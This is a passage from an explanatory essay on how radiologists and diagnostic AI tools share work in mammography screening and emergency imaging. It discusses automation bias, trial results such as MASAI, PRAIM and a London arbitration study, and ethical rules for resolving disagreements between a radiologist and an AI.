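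One variant avoids some of that extra work by counting the AI's opinion as the second reading only if it matches the first reader's. Otherwise, a second human reads the case. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a simulation of this variant by Ng and colleagues on more than 280,000 mammography examinations. In the simulation, second human readings fell by up to 87% while screening performance stayed about the same. However, no second human reads the case when the first reader and the AI make the same mistake.

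In triage, the AI changes only the order of the queue. In a safety net, the AI raises an alert only after a human has called a case normal, and only if its score is very high. Some programmes hold the alert until two humans have agreed that the case is normal. In one such programme, an arbitrator reviewed the cases that only the AI had flagged, which detected an additional 0.7 to 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women screened. In rule-out, a low score ends the human reading or prevents it from starting.

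| Arrangement | Who can catch whose errors | Human workload | Delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human first, AI second | The AI can expose the reader's misses, and the reader can reject its false flags | A full reading plus a check of each flag | Seconds per flag | The reader clings to a wrong first opinion or gives up a right one |
| Both together | The same, but the reader has no opinion formed without the AI | One full reading | Almost none | The reader follows a wrong flag or neglects unmarked areas |
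| AI first, human second | The reader can correct the AI, but nothing checks the reader afterwards | One reading instead of two, where double reading was the rule | Almost none | The reader accepts the AI's mistakes or dismisses its correct flags |
| AI as independent second reader | Each can catch the other's misses, if the arbitrator agrees | One reading fewer, but more arbitration | A wait for arbitration when they disagree | The arbitrator rejects a correct AI recall |
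| Triage | The reader can catch the AI's errors once the scan comes up, but the AI does not check the reader | Unchanged | Shorter for flagged scans, longer for the others | An urgent scan that the AI missed moves down the queue |
| Safety net | The AI can catch the reader's misses, and the reader can reject the alert | A full reading plus a few alerts | A minute or so per alert | The reader dismisses a correct alert or relies on the net |
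| Rule-out | Nobody can catch the AI's misses | Falls with the share of cases ruled out | None for cleared cases | A missed disease that no person saw |

Triage can save urgent patients a lot of time. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a simulation in which the average wait for a report on a collapsed lung fell from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes. In a working hospital, the wait for reports on CT scans that showed a blood clot in the lungs fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. But moving some scans forward delays others. Suppose each scan takes ten minutes and a patient with a bleed that the software missed is fifth in line. If the software moves three later scans to the front, that patient waits another half hour. In the simulation, the longest waits could grow unless the hospital added safeguards. One possible safeguard is a time limit after which any scan goes to the front.

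### When readers follow wrong advice

A second reading helps only if the two readers can make different mistakes. Suppose a radiologist and an AI tool each miss 20 of 100 cancers. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only about four of the same cancers, but if they miss the same 20, the second reading catches no additional cancers. Showing one reader the other's opinion makes shared misses more likely, because the second reader may adopt the first one's mistake.

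The best-known measurement of this effect is in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. With each mammogram they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

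| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment included no readings without a suggestion, so it doesn't show how many of the errors the wrong advice caused, and some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult anyway. *Augmentation or erosion* adds that the AI's error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of tools in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The figures are good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but they don't reliably show how often this happens in a clinic.

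The same review describes an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally under both labels. Ordinary double reading therefore carries a similar risk when the second reader knows the first reader's opinion.

AI can also mislead readers by failing to flag a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later eye-tracking experiment in which ten British screening readers each read 60 examinations with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. Because the experiment included unaided readings of the same cases, it isolates the effect of the AI better than Dratsch's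 does. However, it was small, and its test set contained an unusually large number of AI errors.

The remedies Dratsch suggested to RSNA included showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its results, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Accountability may not work as intended. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists followed false "abnormal" results slightly more often when they knew the results would stay on file.

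### When readers ignore good advice

Other radiologists gave the AI too little weight in an experiment that Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The experiment had professional radiologists assess cases with or without AI predictions, and with or without contextual information that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The radiologists also treated the predictions as statistically independent of their own impressions.

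The second mistake is to count the same evidence twice by treating the AI's flag as independent of what the radiologist has seen. Suppose 1 patient in 100 has a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 99. The radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 99, or about 9%. The AI then flags the patient. On its own, a flag would also multiply the odds by ten. If the AI has found separate evidence, the odds become 100 to 99, or about 50%. But if it has only responded to the same shadow, the chance is still about 9%.

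Among 140 radiologists in this experiment, experience and familiarity with AI tools also did not reliably predict who would benefit from AI assistance. A hospital therefore can't assume that its junior staff will gain the most. In Dratsch's study, the inexperienced radiologists were the easiest to mislead.

The same radiologist can trust an AI both too much and too little. Suppose a radiologist and a tool disagree about 100 cases, and the tool is right in 70 of them. A radiologist who accepts the tool's suggestion half the time, without being able to tell which suggestions are good, will reject 35 correct ones and accept 15 wrong ones. That makes 50 errors, compared with 30 for someone who always follows the tool. Trusting the tool more would reduce the total, but the radiologist would also accept more wrong suggestions unless they learned to recognise them.

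AI assistance does help in some settings. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports a study in which 61 readers from 17 countries assessed prostate MRI scans. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. In the AI-STREAM study in Korea, where one radiologist reads each screening mammogram, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. AI assistance therefore need not fail as it did in Agarwal's experiment, but none of these studies shows which features of the task or software made the difference.

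### AI as the first reader in Strasbourg

Sossavi and colleagues tested AI-first reading at a hospital in Strasbourg. They collected mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had breast cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI tool each read all the cases and put boxes around suspicious findings. Four other radiologists then acted as second readers and made the final decision. Each read every case once, half with the AI's boxes and half with a human's. In half of the cases, chosen separately, they also learned whether a person or the AI had read first. All the boxes looked alike, so their appearance did not reveal the source.

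The researchers scored each breast separately:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Human first readers alone | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Final decision, AI first | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Final decision, human first | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

(The paper's abstract presents the third row as the AI's own performance, but the results section gives the AI figures shown in the first row.)

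The AI raised many more false alarms than the human first readers, and the second readers removed only some of them. But the second readers were better at correcting the AI than at correcting colleagues. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. Second readers corrected 19.1% of errors when they knew the source of the first reading and 13.6% when they did not.

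Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as healthy scepticism towards the AI. They had told the second readers how well the tool performed and where it often failed. Another explanation is that some of the AI's errors were easier to recognise. Second readers rejected 63% of its false flags on large, benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses. The statistical model accounted for whether the first reading was wrong, but not how obvious the error was.

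Scepticism also led second readers to dismiss 13 correct findings by the first reader, all of them from the AI. Each half of the experiment included roughly 184 readings of a breast with cancer, so accepting those 13 flags would have raised the final sensitivity of AI-first reading from 85% to about 92%, slightly above that of human-first reading.

Second readers often missed the same cancers as first readers. First readers missed cancer 52 times, and second readers missed it in 32 of those cases (62%), compared with only 13 of the 316 cases (4%) where the first reader had found it. Some cancers are hard for everyone to find, and a missing box may also have discouraged second readers from searching, but the study cannot separate these causes.

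The researchers did not show the readers any earlier mammograms for comparison, and the second readers recalled far more women than screening programmes do, many of which recall only a few per cent. After the researchers adjusted for how rare cancer is in screening, the estimated recall rate was 20.8% with AI first and 16.8% with a human first. The difference between the two arrangements is more informative than the rates themselves, though a stricter threshold for the AI might have narrowed it. One of the researchers works for the tool's manufacturer.

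### The Swedish trial: AI decides how many people read

Evidence from real screening covers several quite different arrangements. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined the results of three prospective trials but advised against using the combined figure, because the trials were designed to answer different questions. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the largest of the three and the only randomized one, included nearly 106,000 women at four Swedish sites.

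In the study by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and the second knew the first one's opinion. Readers were instructed to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

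Readers in MASAI saw the risk score from the start, in the worklist and beside the images. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but readers examined the images before switching the marks on. Their reading therefore came after the AI's score but before its marks. A radiologist who opened an examination with a score of 2 already knew that the software had rated it low risk.

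*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of the screening itself. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the full results.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
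| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, without a significant increase in recalls. This is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but the trial tested all its parts together, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the marks, the visible scores, the double reading of high-risk cases or the instruction to recall the top 1%. A hospital that used the same software but left out some of these steps could get different results.

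ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. The trial does not establish that. Its confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if it produced at most 20% more, so it passed, but the true effect could be zero.

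Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening round. Some might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and the number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not rise. Only later screening rounds can show how many of the extra cancers needed finding.

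The arrangement also relied on experienced radiologists. Only those with more than two years' experience could read cases alone, and 14 of the 16 had more than five years in breast imaging. The software failed to process 342 examinations, which two radiologists read in the ordinary way. A hospital that adopts the system needs enough staff for these double readings too.

### The German study: a safety net beside two readers

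The German PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read each examination independently, and a consensus meeting discussed it if either found it suspicious. Each radiologist could choose, for each examination, whether to use viewing software with AI. The examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of them did.

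The software tagged examinations with very low scores as "normal". These made up about 59% of examinations in the AI group, and radiologists could see the tag in the worklist before opening the images. The software also had a safety net for examinations with very high scores. The radiologist first read these images without any marks. An alert appeared only if the radiologist then called the examination normal. It marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

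In the AI group, 3,959 of 260,739 examinations scored high enough for the safety net, and the alert appeared in 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in eleven helped to find a cancer, although the other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. This yield is much better than most flagging tools achieve in screening, because the threshold was very high and the alert appeared only when the radiologist was not already suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues planned to use two to three years of follow-up to find out how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts had also pointed to cancers.

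Overall, the adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rates were similar. These figures are less reliable than MASAI's because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the others, which left more cancers in the control group. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read either way. Before that correction, the rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without. More than half of the extra cancers were confined to the milk ducts, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

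The "normal" tag deserves as much attention as the alerts. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They may have been quicker because the images were easier, or because the tag had reassured them. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may exploit automation bias to prevent needless recalls. The same bias could lead a radiologist to overlook a cancer that the software had missed. Even so, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in examinations tagged "normal".

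Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened under rule-out, with nobody reading the tagged examinations. Reading would have fallen by 57%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. In the AI group, the programme would have avoided 1,905 recalls and missed those 20 cancers, or one cancer for every 95 recalls avoided.

Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a similar calculation from Norway, based on 30,724 three-dimensional mammography examinations. If radiologists read only the examinations that the AI rated high risk, human reading would fall by about 70%, but 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found would be missed.

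Both calculations make rule-out look promising, but they count only the cancers that radiologists found, so the losses exclude any cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed. This does not bias the comparison with human reading much, since the radiologists missed those cancers too. A bigger uncertainty is that radiologists who see only suspicious examinations may recall more or fewer women than they do now, which a calculation based on past decisions cannot predict.

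### Whether the human should judge first or last

Philosophers disagree about whether the physician or the AI should go first. Kempt and Nagel, in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, want the physician to diagnose first and the AI to give a second opinion. If the AI agrees, the physician may proceed. If it disagrees, another physician gives a third opinion, under what they call the rule of disagreement. They worry that if the AI went first, a physician could construct a diagnosis to fit its answer. To prevent this, they propose software that responds only after the physician has decided, and they appeal to physicians' professional ethics.

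Wadden (2024), in *Naming and Diffusing the Understanding Objection in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the doctor must read second. When the AI reads second, it checks the doctor's work, and a doctor who overrules it may fear a malpractice claim or pressure from the hospital. Wadden takes this worry from Grote and Berens, who also warn that a mistaken AI second opinion can make experts doubt sound judgements and lead novices to rely on it too much. If the AI reads first, the doctor checks its reading, has the final say, and can justify a disagreement by pointing to both readings. Wadden admits that this order does not fully protect novices.

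Kempt and Nagel want the physician to form an opinion that the AI has not influenced, while Wadden wants the physician to make the final decision. A hospital can have both if the same radiologist reads the image before seeing the AI's flags and then makes the final decision. MASAI used this sequence for its marks and PRAIM for its alerts.

Reading the image before seeing the AI's output does not remove the AI's influence. The radiographers and students tested by Rainey and colleagues judged each X-ray first, and wrong AI output still lowered their accuracy by about four percentage points. A doctor who dismisses a flag that later proves correct is also legally exposed, whichever reading came first. Kempt and Nagel's third opinion would offer more protection, but it would take up too much of physicians' time with a tool that marks many harmless spots. With the detector in the Dutch emergency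 department study, a second physician would mostly have confirmed the first one's rejections. A third opinion suits tools that give one verdict on the whole case and are usually right.

None of these studies directly settles the question of order. In Strasbourg, the person making the final decision always read second, and only the first reader changed. In a direct test, the same radiologists would use the same tool on similar cases, seeing the flags from the start in half the cases and after their first reading in the rest. Researchers would then count both the wrong flags the radiologists accepted and the right ones they rejected.

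Until someone runs such a test, human-first reading is the better default for difficult images that a person will read in full anyway. The reader forms an opinion without the AI's influence, and trainees keep practising searching alone. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* points out that an early alert takes away a trainee's chance to look first without prompting. Human-first reading takes longer because the reader has to return to the image after the flags appear. Where flags are frequent and the reader has only 25 seconds, a safety net with a high threshold is more practical than revealing every mark.

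### Giving humans and AI separate work

If radiologists cannot tell when to trust the AI, hospitals could stop asking them to combine its opinion with their own. The computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol propose this in an editorial that RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes. They outline three models:

- In the AI-first model, the AI does preparatory work, such as collecting the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
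- In the doctor-first model, the radiologist interprets the images, and the AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- In the case allocation model, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they work on the rest together.

"AI-first" means something different here than in Strasbourg, because the AI does not judge the image before the radiologist does. Hospitals could also switch between workflows. A trauma centre might have the AI read chest X-rays first at night, and have doctors read them first when they are teaching.

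An experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports the proposal, though not independently, since Rajpurkar worked on both. They conclude that unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI predictions can be corrected, it is best to give cases either to a human or to the AI, and rarely to a human with AI assistance.

The screening trials suggest otherwise. Radiologists in MASAI saw both the AI's scores and its marks, and still found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without AI. One possible reason is that they also had rules for using the AI's opinion, which covered how many people should read each case, when to switch on the marks, and which women to recall unless there was an obvious reason not to. The radiologists in Agarwal's study had to decide for themselves how much weight to give a prediction. Clear rules like MASAI's may achieve part of what Rajpurkar and Topol want without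 leaving any case to the AI alone.

The first two models carry less risk of a missed lesion than case allocation, because a radiologist still interprets every image. A poor summary of the patient's history or a careless draft report can also mislead, however. Case allocation, which includes rule-out, depends on the AI recognising which cases it can safely handle alone. PRAIM's radiologists found about one cancer in every 7,700 examinations tagged "normal". A screening programme might accept that rate, but it would first need to know how many more cancers appeared in those women later. A hospital can't apply that rate to emergency chest scans, where serious disease is far more common and a missed finding may need treatment the same day.

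## Resolving a disagreement between the radiologist and the AI

Medical ethicists have discussed three rules for settling a disagreement between a radiologist and an AI: follow the AI, let the radiologist overrule it, or ask another physician. Each rule has a good argument for it but fails in some cases. A British screening study published in March 2026 shows what happened when human readers overruled an AI more than two thousand times.

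### Following the AI

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that a family doctor who is unsure how to interpret an MRI scan should adopt the opinion of an MRI expert, who knows more and makes fewer mistakes. By the same reasoning, if an AI system outperformed the expert in these ways, the expert should adopt the AI's opinion. They call this an epistemic obligation, meaning a duty about what to believe. Other considerations could override it, such as practical know-how that nobody can program into a machine, or a patient's right to refuse AI.

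Bjerring and Busch don't conclude that hospitals should adopt this rule. They assume that a superior AI will exist in the future, and their main claim is that following it would conflict with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and decide together. Pozzi and colleagues also count Grote and Berens among the supporters of deference. Grote and Berens imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. They say that deferring to the algorithm seems reasonable because it probably learned from several experts. But they also warn about mistaken AI advice, so they are explaining why deference is tempting more than recommending it.

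On yes-or-no questions, an AI that is more accurate overall than the radiologist on the same cases is right in more than half of their disagreements, which is some reason to defer to it. When the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree.

An AI that is right in most of its disagreements with a radiologist can still be wrong in most disagreements of one kind. Suppose the two disagree about 100 scans. On 60 of them, the radiologist reports an abnormality and the AI doesn't, and the AI is right about 55. On the other 40, the AI flags an abnormality and the radiologist sees none, and the AI is right about only 5. The AI is right about 60 of the 100 scans, but a radiologist who followed its flags would be wrong about 35 of the 40 it flagged.

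Comparisons on isolated images can also exaggerate the AI's advantage. Bjerring and Busch mention a study of eye scans in which the gap between AI and clinicians shrank considerably once the clinicians could see the patient's history and notes. A tool that outperforms radiologists on single images might not outperform radiologists who can also see the patient's earlier scans.

### Letting the radiologist overrule the AI

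Hospitals that leave the final decision to the radiologist already follow the second rule. According to *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, most authors expect physicians to keep their authority and remain responsible for the consequences. Pozzi and colleagues say the rule is quick, protects patients from some AI errors, leaves no doubt about who is responsible, and may be easier for patients to accept.

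Pozzi and colleagues mainly object that guidelines let humans overrule an AI without explaining when they should. A radiologist who rejects a flag out of dislike for the software complies with such guidelines as fully as one who has a good reason. Pozzi and colleagues also cite a 2015 roller coaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where a person overrode a computerised safety system and five people suffered serious injuries. The crash shows that overruling a machine can do harm, but it is a poor guide to how often radiologists should do so, because most of the flags they see are false. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that there is little research on patients harmed because a doctor overruled a correct AI.

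### Asking another physician

Under the rule of disagreement, a physician may proceed if the AI agrees but must get another physician's opinion if it doesn't. Kempt and Nagel (2021) give the full argument for this rule in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. Two doctors with similar expertise and the same evidence are peers, so each should become less confident on learning that the other disagrees. They can then exchange reasons. For example, one might point to a nodule's spiky margin and the other to a scan from two years ago that shows the same nodule. Either one of them changes their mind or they agree that they need more evidence.

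An AI can't exchange reasons with a physician, because it has no reasons of the kind a doctor gives and doesn't respond to the physician's. Kempt and Nagel doubt that explanation software solves the problem, because the physician still has to interpret its output as reasons. The physician therefore can't argue with the AI's result or simply ignore it, but still has to answer for the decision. A second physician can exchange reasons with the first and shares the responsibility.

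Kempt and Nagel support this with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion, and the colleague gives a different diagnosis but dies before explaining it. Kempt and Nagel argue that the physician should not simply adopt the diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. That seems right, but the diagnosis is still evidence, even without reasons. The physician would surely look again at whatever the colleague had pointed to, and would look harder if the colleague had usually been right in such disputes.

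How much evidence the AI's output provides depends on the case. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* points out that an AI's certification applies to a population, while the clinician has to decide about one person.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying too. A physician and an AI can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. Jongsma and Sand argue that if an opaque tool's disagreement requires another physician's opinion, so does its agreement. But having a second physician review every case would make diagnosis take longer than it did without AI, which they consider a possible reason to reject the rule.

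The radiologist and the AI can agree and still be wrong. But agreements may not all need as much scrutiny as disagreements, because mistakes may be much rarer among them. We can use the British study to compare how often mistakes occur in each group.

Another option is to involve the patient. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* objects that patients can't reasonably be asked to choose between a doctor and an algorithm when they can't assess either. This is a good objection when the question is whether a spot on a scan is a nodule, but patients choosing a treatment have information about their own lives and fears that neither the doctor nor the AI has.

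### The embolism case

Pozzi and colleagues use an invented case to show why they think no single rule is enough. A 75-year-old patient with chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lungs. The clot is small and is in one of the smaller arteries. Doctors usually give blood thinners for an acute embolism because as many as 30% of patients die without treatment. But blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, small clots like this one may not need treatment, and the guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

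In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as human clinicians and has been in routine use for more than five years. PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, wants to give no drugs and to monitor the patient closely. The patient seems stable and is worried about blood thinners because of earlier bad experiences.

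If Dr Parker simply follows PE-TER, she ignores what she has learned from seeing and talking to the patient, but overruling it means losing whatever it has detected in the data of similar patients. Asking a second physician could delay treatment, and that physician might recommend a third option, such as drugs that dissolve the clot. Delay matters little in this example because the patient is stable and her own plan is to wait and watch, but it would be serious for a patient who was getting worse.

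Pozzi and colleagues propose first finding out what the disagreement is about. It may be about evidence, because Dr Parker has examined the patient and PE-TER may have relied mainly on the scan. It may be about how much weight the evidence deserves. For example, PE-TER may give the earlier bleeding less weight than Dr Parker does, even if its data include it. Or it may be about values, because both recommendations are cautious, but PE-TER's guards against the clot and Dr Parker's against bleeding.

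Once Dr Parker knows the source of the disagreement, she can do more than accept or reject the recommendation. She can look for more evidence, repeat a test, change a dose or refer the patient to a specialist. Pozzi and colleagues suggest she might choose a short course of blood thinners, which would give PE-TER's recommendation some weight without following it fully.

However, a compromise is not always safer. A short course still carries some risk of bleeding and may protect less well against clots, so Dr Parker should choose it only if it is the best option for this patient. Pozzi and colleagues write that PE-TER compares this patient, who has kidney disease and a history of bleeding, with others who are stable and generally healthy. If a real system did that, it would be using the wrong comparison group, and Dr Parker should discount its advice instead of compromising.

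*I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel, 2022) separates errors from real disagreements, using three imaginary patients whom a physician and an AI assess for breast cancer. In the first case, the physician has copied down the wrong treatment history, a human mistake. In the second, the AI misreads the images of a patient who has no complaints and reports very advanced cancer, a malfunction. In the third, the physician finds no cancer and the AI finds an early one, but the physician can see how the AI might have reached that result. Only the third case is a real disagreement. Quick checks can catch many mistakes and malfunctions, but some will look like real disagreements until a biopsy or later scan shows whether the patient has cancer.

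Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not have one standard protocol for all disagreements, because the causes vary too much and because both sides can be wrong, or right for different reasons. This is a good argument against deciding in advance whose opinion wins, but a less convincing one against giving radiologists a fixed list of questions to work through, which a department that reads thousands of scans needs. Disputes over images are also usually narrower than Dr Parker's, because they are about whether there is a cancer at the marked spot, and further tests can often settle that.

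### 8,732 arbitrations in British breast screening

Warren and colleagues tested what happens when human readers have to settle many such disputes. They selected past mammograms of 50,000 women from two NHS screening centres in London. They excluded 4,354 women whose examinations Google's tool could not handle, for instance because of breast implants, and 44 with poor records. For the remaining 45,602, they knew who had been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

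The researchers then compared two arrangements. The human arm used the decisions of the two readers who had judged each mammogram at the time. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the tool's. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it under each centre's usual rules. Each pair looked at the current mammogram and any from the previous screening round before seeing the earlier opinions and the AI's boxes. Because the mammograms were old, the outcome did not affect any patient's care.

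The table shows how many of the 723 women with cancer were marked for recall by at least one reader (human or AI) before arbitration, and how many the arbitrators recalled. These counts are calculated from the study's percentages.

| When the cancer was found | Women | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
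| Between screenings | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screening | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

(The human arm starts with a perfect score in the first row because these are the cancers that the original human readers found.)

Final sensitivity was similar in both arms, at 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, as was specificity, at 96.8% and 96.5%. Sensitivity looks low because the count includes interval cancers and next-round cancers, which the programme found only later. Before arbitration, the AI arm seemed likely to find many of these cancers years earlier, with 124 recalls compared with 51 in the human arm. After arbitration, only 31 and 21 recalls remained, respectively.

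The arbitrators overruled the AI 2,400 times. In 2,307 of these cases, the woman had no cancer, and the arbitrators spared her needless tests. The other 93 women had cancer. The original readers had found 13 of those cancers at this screening, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were next-round cancers.

The arbitrators were therefore right 96% of the time when they overruled the AI. But one in 26 of the women whose AI recall they rejected had cancer, more than twice the rate among all the women in the study (one in 63). If the arbitrators had accepted all 2,400 rejected recalls, they would have recalled about 25 healthy women for each woman with cancer, and follow-up tests might not have found all 93 cancers.

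Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of these 93 women, so Warren and colleagues could check where the AI had put its boxes:

| Position of the AI's boxes | Women |
|---|---|
| Only on the cancer | 24 |
| On the cancer and also elsewhere | 20 |
| On one cancer but not on another | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |

For those last 36 women, the arbitrators may have been right that nothing was wrong at the marked spot, but the cancer was somewhere else. False boxes may also have drawn attention away from correct ones. The 93 women had an average of 1.27 false boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

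Earlier mammograms seem to have influenced many of these decisions. Of the 93 women, 70 (75%) had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. The arbitrators said that the earlier images had changed their decision in 46 of those 70 cases (66%, though the paper's discussion gives 71%). A slow-growing cancer that looks the same as it did three years ago can seem harmless, and the arbitrators may have known that the tool doesn't use earlier images. But the images may also have helped them reject many of the 2,307 false recalls, so these cases don't show that the arbitrators should have ignored earlier images.

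Replacing a human reader with AI halved the number of first and second readings but raised arbitrations from 3,449 to 5,283. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. But on that assumption, the readings and arbitrations they report imply a saving of about a third at both centres. Women whose examinations the tool can't handle would still need two human readers.

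The study also provides evidence on the dispute between Kempt and Nagel and their critics. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, much as the rule of disagreement requires, and its arbitration rate rose with AI from 3.9% to 9.4% of cases. The other centre also arbitrated agreed recalls, and its rate rose from 11.3% to 13.8%. Final sensitivity and specificity were similar at the two centres, so reviewing the agreed recalls brought no obvious benefit, although the centres may have differed in other ways.

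Neither centre reviewed the cases that both readers had passed as normal. In the AI arm, these included 250 of the 723 cancers, which supports Jongsma and Sand's warning about agreement. But these cases came from about 40,000 women, of whom about one in 160 had cancer, compared with one in 26 among the AI recalls that the arbitrators rejected. If each case takes equally long to review, an hour spent on the rejected recalls would cover about six times as many cancers as an hour spent on the agreements, so it makes sense to review the rejected recalls routinely and only a sample of the agreements.

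### Whether better explanations would have helped

The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may have been unable to see why the tool recommended recall, and that better explanations could help find cancers earlier. They also propose naming the type of lesion, showing a confidence value for each box, using earlier images and reducing the number of false boxes.

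The study doesn't test whether explanations would help, because the display showed boxes without scores or reasons throughout the AI arm. To test this, researchers would have to give some pairs of readers an explanation and others only the boxes, then compare their decisions on the same cases.

Better explanations could probably have helped the arbitrators catch only some of the 93 cancers. Where the boxes had missed the cancer, a faithful explanation might have given the arbitrators another reason to reject the recall. Explanations were most likely to have helped with the 24 women whose only boxes were on the cancer, but some of those cancers may have been too faint for any explanation to convince a careful reader. Inexperience may also have contributed. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and their training in interpreting the tool consisted of a ten-minute video and 100 example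 cases.

A more persuasive display could also make readers accept more false recalls. Suppose it helped the arbitrators catch 12 of those 24 cancers but also led them to accept one in ten of the 2,307 false recalls they had rejected. They would then recall about 231 more healthy women, or about 19 for each extra cancer caught. Some programmes might accept that, but they would need to know both how many extra cancers would be caught and how many extra healthy women would be recalled.

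### How much risk remains after a radiologist rejects a flag

A radiologist who sees nothing at a flagged spot needs to know how likely cancer still is. In the earlier screening example, 0.8% of those screened have cancer, and the AI's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Suppose the radiologist's sensitivity is 85% and specificity is 95%.

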